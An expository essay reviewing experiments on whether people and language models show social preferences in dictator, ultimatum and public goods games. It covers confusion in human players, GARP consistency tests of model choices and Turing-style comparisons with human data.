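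Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 participants knowingly play a public goods game with computers instead of people. Participants who contributed lost money, and no one benefited.

The participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In games with human partners, researchers use these answers to sort people into types. The largest group is conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and economists usually interpret this as a wish to be fair. Free riders contribute nothing whatever the others do. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found the same types when people played with computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators, a similar share to that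 found with human partners, and they misunderstood the game more often than the free riders did.

This suggests that many contributors are confused. They may think that matching the others' contributions earns them the most money, when contributing nothing always does. The result also makes the evidence on cross-game consistency harder to interpret. Someone who misunderstands one public goods game will probably misunderstand the next, so a stable misunderstanding can produce the same correlation between games as a stable preference.

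Later studies disagree about how much cooperation confusion can explain. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start. They then contributed significantly more with human partners than with computers, and the mix of player types differed too. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to social preferences and suggest that people who still contribute when playing with computers may be following a norm. By their measure, at most 4 percent of participants misunderstood the game.

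Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment passed the quiz but then failed a question about whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute. The right answer is no. A player who gets it wrong may think that her contribution can influence the others in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier, much larger study in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants failed a similar question. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

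Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they can't show that the longer one removed the confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also cite a finding that people contribute less to computers when the instructions call contributions donations instead of investments. People who think an investment will pay them back would behave this way, whereas a norm of generosity should have led them to give more when contributions were called donations.

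A more direct test is to explain the game. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling people which strategies maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on what they contributed. If confusion were the main reason people contribute, contributions should have fallen. But people can read an explanation and remain confused, as the 74 percent apparently did.

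However, Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* compared 237 published public goods games and found that contributions fell over time as they would if confused players were learning how to earn more. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell fastest when players could see their own payoffs, and more than half of the players said they were trying to make as much money as possible.

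Whether people contribute to computers out of confusion or because they follow a norm, they aren't doing it out of concern for the other players, because no other people are playing. If people contribute 10 dollars with human partners and 6 with computers (invented figures), at most 4 of the 10 can be evidence that they care who benefits. Even 4 may be too high, because some of the difference may be strategic. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people cooperated more with a human than with a computer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but some of them thought they could influence only the human's later choices.

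This problem mostly affects public goods games. A dictator who gives away $2 or a responder who turns down an offer of $3 is unlikely to think she is making money by doing so.

### Is following a norm a social preference?

Defenders of social preferences argue that caring about fairness norms is a social motive, so giving to follow a norm doesn't show that people lack social preferences. In their view, it doesn't matter whether someone shares out of sympathy or because she thinks people ought to share, as long as she gives something up so that someone else is better off.

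The reply works for some norms. A student may refuse to take $5 that another student earned because she thinks taking it would be wrong. Her refusal costs her $5 and depends on what the other student keeps, so it fits the definition of a social preference, although no fixed weight on payoffs describes it.

It works less well for people who share when they know the payoffs but avoid finding out when they can. They seem to care about whether they have acted selfishly, or whether they feel they have. Since Larson and Capra's dictators were anonymous even to the experimenters, they probably wanted to look good to themselves. These people give weight to what others receive, but only when the information is in front of them. Someone who chooses to find out has a stronger claim to the preference, whether she acts from sympathy or to follow a norm.

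The three experiments therefore weaken but don't refute the claim that most people have social preferences. They show that simple games overstate how many people care about the recipient's outcome for its own sake, and that a large part of human giving depends on what seems to be expected in the situation.

### Ten models and five stakes

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten language models using the instructions of an ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011) in Northeast India. The stakes in that experiment ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the highest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version, in which the responder cannot refuse the offer. They ran each combination of game, stake and prior wealth 150 times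 on each model.

Proposers in Andersen and colleagues' experiment read in their instructions that the lowest possible offer would leave them with the most money if the responder also wanted to earn as much as possible. This helps explain why they offered only 19 percent on average, about half the usual figure.

| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more in the ultimatum than in the dictator game |
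|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in India | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that did the opposite failed to grasp the difference between the two games. That is very likely true of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5, whose ultimatum offers were so low that many people would have refused them. Sonnet 4.5's result has at least one other possible explanation, which is that its ultimatum offer of 37 percent was already fairly safe, and a player might give still more to someone who has no say. Besides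 stating a different rule, the ultimatum prompt also contains a longer argument for a low offer.

A higher offer in the ultimatum game is a sign of strategic thinking, not of concern for the other player. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing in the dictator game and reasoned explicitly in the ultimatum game about how little it could offer without being refused.

The stakes had a more orderly effect on people than on models. Proposers in Andersen and colleagues' experiment offered a smaller share as the sum grew. This makes sense even if their preferences stayed the same, because a responder who refuses a fifth of 20,000 rupees gives up about 320 hours' wages. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share steadily, and its share was already very low. Most of the other models' shares went up and down.

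The effect of prior wealth is harder to explain. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, while people showed no significant effect. If anything, a player who dislikes being ahead should offer more when she starts out richer. But all of Polachek and colleagues' prompts told the models to respond as if they were human. A model might follow that instruction by imagining what a well-off person would do, so the results partly measure how well it imitates people.

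### Offers to people and to other models

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in an ultimatum game without any such instruction. In some runs the model played for itself, and in others it advised a human user. The other player was either a person or another AI. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop.

| Model | Average offer | Change when the responder is a person (percentage points) | Lowest share it would accept, on average |
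|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +33 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +15 | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −22 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | +20 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −8 | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +11 | 0.2% |

(The third column covers only the runs in which the model played for itself.)

Four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI. This may reflect concern for people, or the models may only have expected people to refuse low offers more often than an AI would. Running the same comparison in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, would remove the second explanation.

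Average offers above half are stranger. An inequality-averse player never wants to give more than half, and a selfish one has no need to, since hardly any responder would refuse an even split. Mistral 7B offered 62 percent on average, although it would itself have accepted 47. In one case, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI. Most of the reasons the models gave were about avoiding a refusal. Some were wrong, such as references to "tit-for-tat" in a game with only one round. So confusion, which explains some human contributions, may explain some of this generosity too.

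Llama 3.3 70B's offers suggest another explanation. When it played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, it gave away about 92 percent, but when it advised a person in the same position, it recommended offering about 20 percent. A model that has no use for money loses nothing by giving it away, but its user would. Three of the other models also made lower offers on a user's behalf, though the differences were much smaller.

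### From an even split to a currency trade

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play a variant of the dictator game in which the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

The model's role mattered more than the stakes. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6 percent when it advised the dictator. It offered about 29 percent when it played in the first person, and about 51 percent when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to take the dictator's role. Llama 4 Scout moved from about 1 percent to about 45 percent. As in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, some models gave much more when the imaginary money was their own than when it was someone else's.

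Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers, using α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the original. They report their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, the guilt estimates were between about 1.5 and 3.7 in eight of the nine models they could fit, compared with roughly 0.42 in people. Envy was also higher than the human figure of roughly 0.49. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that guilt is below 1, because a player with a guilt of 1.5 would burn a dollar of her own to reduce her lead by a dollar.

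These numbers are much less certain than they look. With random noise of size λ, the offers reveal only how quickly a model's choices thin out on either side of an even split. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, the two rates are:

below half: (2 × guilt − 1) / λ

above half: (2 × envy + 1) / λ

Many combinations of guilt, envy and λ fit the same offers equally well, because there are three unknowns and only two rates. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the estimated guilt of 1.48, envy of 1.82 and λ of 0.313 give rates of about 6.3 and 14.8. A guilt of 0.815, an envy of 0.24 and a λ of 0.1 give the same rates. As long as envy isn't negative, Phi 4's guilt must be at least about 0.71, which is still above the human average. But its envy could be below the human average, and the offers give no evidence that Phi 4 would burn money.

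Some of the models also seem to have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 justified a tiny one by saying that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Neither reason makes sense when the dictator keeps everything after a rejection. If a model offers half to avoid a rejection, the fitted formula will attribute the offer to guilt.

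Cook and colleagues then described the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. The trader loses the discount if the buyer accepts and gets the full price if the buyer refuses, so the best offer for the trader is again zero. Many of the models moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models reached it.

Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' fairness is fragile. However, the new version also changes who owns the money and who receives it. The pot in the dictator game belongs to nobody in particular, while the trader owns the position, and the recipient is now an institution that wants a discount. Most people would probably offer it nothing as well, and nobody would call them selfish. A better test would remove the familiar description but keep a recipient who needs the money and a giver with no special claim to it.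 Researchers would also have to give both versions to people to learn whether models' fairness is more fragile than people's.

### When nobody is paid

The money was imaginary in all three of these studies. Polachek and colleagues' prompt told the models they would be paid cash in private after the experiment, but neither the models nor the recipients received any.

Even in people, hypothetical gifts are weak evidence of generosity because they cost the giver nothing. List describes a 1986 experiment in which students imagined dividing $20 either equally or $18 to $2 in their own favour. Three quarters chose the equal split, making the average gift 40 percent. When other researchers used real money in 1994, the average was about 20 percent. The second experiment also allowed many more divisions, so real money may account for only part of the difference.

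People at least know what $10 is worth to them, but it is unclear what $10 is worth to a model. Suppose a model puts weight v on its own money and w on the recipient's. It gives away a dollar whenever w is greater than v, so its choices show only how the two weights compare. If v is close to zero, even a tiny w is enough to make the model give away everything, as Llama 3.3 70B nearly did. A person who gives away 92 percent of her money probably cares a lot about the recipient, but a model that does the same may just care very little about money.

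The lack of a real recipient is a separate problem, because a model may treat the prompt as a story or as an exam question about a well-known game. If it suspects that no one will receive the money, its choice is weak evidence of how it would treat a real person, since keeping the money or giving it away would affect no one.

Researchers can make the recipient's stakes real fairly cheaply by paying real recipients whatever the model gives them and telling the model so. The model's own stakes are harder to make real, because researchers would need something that the model demonstrably works to keep. One option is a limited budget of tokens that it needs for a task. A model that gives up part of this budget and does worse on its task as a result has made a sacrifice of some kind.

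### Does it matter who benefits?

Even with imaginary money, a researcher can look for evidence that a model cares about the recipient by running the same dictator game twice. In one version, the model is told that a stranger receives the gift, and in the other, that the experimenter deletes it. Whatever makes the model give money in general, such as a habit of choosing even splits or a lack of interest in money, will affect both versions equally, so only the difference between them can be evidence of concern for the recipient.

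If the model gives half both when someone benefits and when no one does, and can correctly say afterwards who gained in each version, its giving doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits. This result would be evidence against a social preference whether or not the money was real. The same applies to a person who contributes as much to a group of computers as to a group of people. The version in which no one benefits shouldn't have an AI as the recipient, because a player could reasonably care about AIs as well.

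A difference between the versions wouldn't prove that the model has a preference, because it may have learned that sharing with people earns approval and wasting money doesn't. But a model that shows no difference fails a minimum requirement for having a preference, which is much stronger evidence against one than giving different amounts in two games.

Researchers could also adapt the other human experiments. Polachek, Araujo, Cook and their colleagues did not let their models take money from the other player or avoid learning what that player would get. To copy List's design, a researcher would run the same model with and without the option to take $5. If the model gives $2.50 without the option and takes $4.50 with it, its giving depends on the list of options, as many people's does. If it gives $2.50 both times, it fits the ordinary theory of inequality aversion better than most of List's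 students did.

For the hidden-payoff game, the model would have a free tool that reveals the other player's payoffs. Many models use tools readily whether or not the information matters, so a high rate of looking isn't enough evidence by itself. The researcher would also need a control in which the tool reveals something irrelevant, such as the other player's seat number. A model that looks up the payoffs more often than the seat numbers, and then gives up a dollar when the interests conflict, would be doing what only 37 percent of Dana and colleagues' dictators did.

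## Giving when its price changes

In an ordinary dictator game, giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar. Experimenters can change that price, for instance by tripling whatever she gives, and then check whether her choices at different prices are consistent. People are much more consistent across prices than across different games.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each token was worth 1 to 4 points, depending on the decision and on who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. Each student made 8 or 11 such decisions, and the experimenters paid out one, chosen at random.

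### Dividing 40 tokens twice

In one of the games, the dictator had 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she kept it and 3 points to the other player if she passed it. Another game reversed these values. Suppose a dictator keeps everything in the first game and passes everything in the second. The first game ends with 40 points for her and none for the other player, or (40, 0), and the second ends with (0, 40).

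In the first game she could have reached (0, 40) by passing about 13 tokens to the other player, with about 27 to spare, but she chose (40, 0). In the second game she could have reached (40, 0) by keeping about 13 tokens, again with about 27 to spare, but she chose (0, 40). If she has any use for the spare tokens, no utility function can account for both choices, because each outcome would have to rank above the other.

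GARP forbids contradictions like this one. Economists call outcome A "revealed preferred" to outcome B if the player could afford B when she chose A, or if a series of such choices leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B, GARP requires that she never choose B when A would cost less than her budget. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function would have produced them.

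The table shows the points for the dictator and the other player under five ways of choosing.

| How the dictator chooses | Passed tokens worth 3, kept tokens worth 1 | Kept tokens worth 3, passed tokens worth 1 | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, then passes everything | 40 and 0 | 0 and 40 | Fails |
| Always makes the payoffs equal | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | Passes |
| Always keeps everything | 40 and 0 | 120 and 0 | Passes |
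| Gives every token to whoever gets more from it | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 | Passes |
| Always passes half the tokens | 20 and 60 | 60 and 20 | Passes |

### How serious a contradiction is

Some violations are trivial, so researchers also use a score, the Afriat efficiency index. They count A as revealed preferred to B only if B would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The score is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. A score of 1 means the choices fit a utility function, or would after a tiny adjustment.

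In the example, each rejected outcome would have cost a third of the budget, so the index is 0.33, which is extremely low. A dictator who passes 8 tokens in the first game and 32 in the second gets (32, 24) and then (24, 32). Each of these outcomes would have cost about 34.7 of the 40 tokens in the other game, so the index is 0.87.

A dictator who keeps everything in the first game and equalises payoffs in the second also violates GARP, but her index is 1. Equal payoffs would have cost exactly 40 tokens in the first game, so reducing the budget even slightly removes the contradiction.

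### Whether the test would catch random choices

Passing a consistency test is informative only if someone without a stable preference would probably fail it. The two 40-token games are a poor test by themselves. Apart from exact ties, a dictator contradicts herself only if she gives away fewer than 10 tokens in the first game and more than 30 in the second. Someone who picks a number at random in each game has a one in four chance of making each of these choices, so she makes both, and fails, only about 6 percent of the time.

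Choosers have more chances to contradict themselves when more budgets cross one another. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78.1 percent failed with 8 budgets and 94.7 percent failed with 11.

### How people did

Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and 14 of those had an index of 1. The other four scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.83. Andreoni and Miller treat 0.95 as close enough, so more than 98 percent of the students passed.

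That figure slightly overstates the students' consistency. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) calculated in *Individual Preferences for Giving* that random choosers average 0.91 when they face only 8 budgets, so a score of 0.95 isn't far above chance. Better evidence is that about 90 percent of students had no violations, compared with 22 percent of random choosers with 8 budgets.

Fisman and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which 76 Berkeley undergraduates each chose from 50 budgets by picking a point on a graph. Only 8 never violated GARP, but 71 percent had an index above 0.90 and 54 percent were above 0.95. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, their average index was 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. Most of the students therefore gave much as someone with a stable preference would.

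These results don't mean that people have the particular preferences Fehr and Schmidt describe. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students a further task, in which the division of tokens was fixed and the student decided how many cents each token was worth, from 0 to 10. In one case the student had 10 tokens and the other player had 130. Lowering the value by a cent cost the student 10 cents and narrowed the gap by 120 cents, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula anyone with an envy above 10/120, or about 0.08, should have made the tokens worthless. About half of Blanco and colleagues' players had an envy above 0.52, yet only 7 of the 34 students lowered the value at all in this case, and only one chose zero in any of the five cases. People may turn down low ultimatum offers to punish the proposer, and that motive is absent here.

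### Passing with a rule

Forty of Andreoni and Miller's students always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more from them. These students, 43 percent of the sample, each behaved as if following a one-line instruction, and so passed GARP perfectly.

In the harder experiment, all 8 students without a violation always kept everything, and everyone who gave anything away contradicted themselves at least once. Among these students, a perfect score over many budgets came from a very simple, selfish policy, so such a score is not a sign of strong concern for others.

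So satisfying GARP can be evidence of a social preference only in someone who gives, and even then the choices could come from a memorised rule such as "make the payoffs equal" rather than concern for the recipient. This matters more for models than for people. Economists had wondered whether human generosity was too erratic to come from any preference, and GARP is a good way to find out because random choosers fail it. The usual suspicion about a language model is that it has learned how a generous player chooses, and we would expect such a model to pass.

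### GPT-3.5 outscores people

The best-known test of this kind on a language model is in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023). (A different Chen estimated GPT-4o's guilt with Hansen and Lu.) They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and had it divide 100 points at 25 pairs of prices. In one version, the points bought money for itself and for a randomly matched stranger. In the other three, they bought two risky assets, payments today and in a month, or meat and tomatoes. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

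In the version about giving, 81 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations. The average index was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people. The test was powerful enough to detect random choice, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

To check that the model wasn't just clustering its choices in one area, Chen and colleagues tested whether it bought relatively less of whatever became relatively more expensive. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.951 for the model and −0.681 for people, where −1 is a perfect score. But a model that ignored the prices and always spent 50 points on each side would also score exactly −1, because 50 points buy less of something when its price goes up. So a good score doesn't show that the model was weighing one payoff against the other.

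Chen and colleagues then fitted a standard utility function to the choices:

U = [a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the amounts of the two items and *a* is the weight on the first. When ρ is 1, only the weighted total matters, and the lower ρ is, the more the chooser cares about balance between the two amounts. The pooled estimates were:

| First item and second item | GPT-3.5: a | GPT-3.5: ρ | People: a | People: ρ |
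|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money and a stranger's money | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Better and worse outcome of a risky choice | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first row that GPT-3.5 was more other-regarding than people. At equal prices, its estimated parameters imply giving away about 47 percent of the points, compared with about 18 percent for people. But its parameters are almost the same in all four rows, so by these estimates it traded off a stranger's money against its own in much the same way as it traded off tomatoes against meat. People clearly distinguished between the two.

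The simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would also produce these numbers, because it is always the best choice when *a* and ρ are both 0.5. When a point buys 3 cents for the stranger and 1 cent for the model, the model passes 75 of its 100 points, and when the rates are reversed it passes 25. Someone could follow this rule without knowing what the points were for. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 did this, since pooling many runs can hide different patterns, but they fit the rule at least as well as they fit concern for a stranger.

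### The same prices in other words

GPT-3.5 became less consistent when the instructions changed slightly. The original prompt stated prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the available choices stayed the same, but its average consistency index for giving fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 percent of the runs scored below 0.9. When they offered 11 divisions to choose from instead of asking for amounts, the index fell to 0.871. People's scores dropped less in both cases.

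A score of 0.698 may be hardly better than chance. Fisman and colleagues' random choosers averaged 0.91 with 8 budgets and 0.60 with 50, so with 25 they would probably have scored between those averages, although the two experiments drew their budgets differently.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may fall back on "50-50 split", a common phrase in writing about dividing things, when the format is unfamiliar. This can't fully explain the result, because a model that always split its points equally would have passed. GPT-3.5 must have switched between several ways of choosing, or made many errors. The 0.997 is therefore evidence of a stable policy under one way of stating prices, and people kept more of their consistency when the wording changed.

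### Consistency in newer models

GPT-3.5 is now old, and later models have done well on related tests. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied GARP to moral choices and found that seven models passed at the 5 percent significance level, including a version of GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The paper suggests that the models resemble one another because they learned the same norms from their training text.

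Two experiments tested the consistency of models' choices, but neither involved giving. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether models meet four requirements of standard decision theory, including ranking options completely and without cycles. Models that reasoned before answering met these requirements more often than models that didn't. In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, adding a third asset that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although the model's ranking stayed consistent.

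In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites Wen's 2025 finding that telling a model to be an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially lowered its GARP compliance. Andrews also points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that a richer test might find more violations. With two goods, a chain of choices can't reveal a contradiction unless some pair of choices already does. A dictator game with one recipient always has two goods, but a second recipient would add a third. Fisman and colleagues included three-person budgets in the experiment they published in 2007.

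Developers may soon be able to raise these scores directly. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training by 1 minus its Afriat index, so that it learns to avoid contradictions. The penalty is zero for any choices that fit some utility function, whether that function gives other people a large weight or none. Andrews says that "coherence is not enough" and that the resulting preferences could be terrible. Buchanan and Foster went further and trained a model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude.

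A preference that someone instilled on purpose can still be real, since parents do something similar. But once developers train models on budget problems, a high GARP score will mostly be evidence that the training worked, so researchers will need to test models on unfamiliar games, as the different-test standard requires.

### Several orderings in one model

A failed consistency test is also hard to interpret. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model may contradict itself because it switches between several rankings, each of which is consistent.

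They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

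Random error around a single ranking can produce some cycles like this. If that were the only cause, a model that picked A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time would pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found larger departures from this pattern than a single noisy ranking could explain. The cycles remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

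In their alternative, the model first draws one of several rankings, each with its own probability, and then chooses according to that ranking, with some noise. In most cases this predicted choices on pairs it hadn't been fitted to at least as well as a single ranking did, and the improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. Fitting the car dilemma choices required the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, one for Gemma 4 31B, and about 2.6 for the human data. The human data came from many different people, so that figure doesn't describe how many rankings one person has.

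Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and the main one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They also acknowledge that errors that affect several items together could look like multiple rankings. They use "preference" only to mean that a model chooses *as if* it had one.

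None of the four tasks involved giving, but the 40-token games show what switching between policies would do there. Suppose a model is equally likely, before each game, to be completely selfish or to equalise the payoffs. Each policy passes GARP on its own. But if the model is selfish when passed tokens are worth more and equalises when kept tokens are worth more, its two choices contradict each other, which will happen in a quarter of all pairs.

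The same effect is larger in Andreoni and Miller's data. Andreoni and Miller created 50,000 artificial players by drawing each choice at random from those real students had made on the same budget. With 8 budgets, 76.4 percent of these players violated GARP, almost as high a share as among players who chose purely at random. Only about 10 percent of the real students violated it. A language model learns from the writing of many people, and if it answered each budget like a different one of them, it would probably violate GARP in the same way.

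### What a higher score than people's is evidence for

A model that beats people on this test therefore hasn't chosen at random or imitated a different person on each budget. If it also gave money away, its gifts follow a stable policy, at least when it is asked that way.

The model's lead over people is much weaker evidence that it cares more about the recipient. People commit some violations through inattention, awkward arithmetic or an imprecise mouse click, and a model can avoid these without valuing anyone's payoff. The difference between 0.997 and 0.967 therefore at least partly reflects carefulness.

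The price test can still be useful if researchers combine it with the earlier control, in which the experimenter deletes the gift. They would compare the amounts the model passes at each price rather than the consistency scores, which could be perfect in both versions. If the model passes more when a person benefits, and still does when the prices are stated differently, a rule about exchange rates can't explain its choices.

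## Matching human results that are in the training data

In a price test, researchers compare a model's choices with one another. They can also compare the model's choices with people's and see whether anyone could tell them apart. Alan Turing proposed this kind of comparison in 1950, with a test in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that participants did no better than chance at identifying the human in conversation when the alternative was one of three suitably prompted AI systems.

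### A Turing test with games

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to economic games in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 play every role in six games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, 30 times each. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students. For each role, the researchers repeatedly drew one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random, and counted whichever was more common among people as more likely to be human.

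| Player compared with a random person | More typical choice | Equally typical | Less typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

By this measure, GPT-4 scored as more human than a randomly chosen person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that, by the logic of Turing's test, a machine should never outperform people. It can do so here because only typical choices score well, so a player who always makes the most common choice can't lose, even though real people often make unusual ones. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who also knew how the model plays would identify such a player every time.

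In the dictator game, GPT-4 always gave exactly half. It won 46 percent of the comparisons, tied 21 percent and lost 34 percent. It could lose only to a choice more common than an even split, and the percentages allow only one such choice, made by about a third of the people. That choice was presumably to keep everything. If so, a one-line program that always keeps everything would have won about 66 percent of the comparisons and tied the rest, passing more convincingly than GPT-4.

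Cooperation can also count against a model in games where the typical choice is selfish, because the test measures how typical a player's choices are. In the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people. Since defecting was more typical, GPT-4 lost half of the comparisons and won only 4 percent.

Mei and colleagues also estimated that the chatbots' choices are best explained by the goal of weighting their own and their partner's payoffs equally. That estimate is more relevant to social preferences than the pass rate, but it comes from the same well-known games.

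*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Llama 3.1 405B did best, winning 46.4 percent of its comparisons. But each model's choices clustered around a few common human ones, and none came close to the full human spread. A version of GPT-3.5, the model that had failed Mei and colleagues' test, came closest. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to four models' scores on the Afriat index, which measures consistency across prices. All four passed, while simulated random choosers failed.

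### An average, a spread and a change over time

Suppose half the people in an experiment give nothing and the other half give $8. A model that always gives $4 matches their average, although nobody gave $4. A model that gives $0 or $8 with equal probability reproduces the full distribution. This makes it a better stand-in for the group, but its choices are weaker evidence of a stable preference, because a player with a stable preference should give similar amounts each time.

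A change over time is harder to match. In repeated public goods games, people start by contributing about half of their money and then contribute less and less. A model can match the first round without responding to the other players, but people's contributions in later rounds depend partly on what the others have done.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human results. Copies of the same model played one another. Bin Tareaf set in advance how close a match had to be, for example within 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and 10 for public goods contributions.

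| Human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Average dictator gift of 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in 20–50% of prisoner's dilemma rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods contribution of about 50% in round 1 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution of about 15% in round 10 | 0 of 11 |
| A clear decline in public goods contributions | 1 of 11 |

The one model that matched the average human ultimatum offer, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 40 percent with no measurable variation between runs. It probably made the same offer nearly every time, whereas people's offers vary. In the public goods game, seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three didn't change. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, falling from 15 percent to zero, so it matched the direction of the human change but not the level.

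These models make poor substitutes for groups of people, but that doesn't mean they lack social preferences. A player who keeps contributing when people would have stopped may be more cooperative than they are. Matching the decline in people's contributions wouldn't have been good evidence of a social preference either. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that has no concern for others and contributes according to what they contributed before. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent, much as people's do.

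All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Looking for memorised results

When a model's answers match people's, it may be repeating text about these games from its training data, or giving the kind of fair-sounding answer that its later training rewarded. For example, it could have memorized that proposers offer about 40 percent. But this possibility doesn't prove that the model copied the result.

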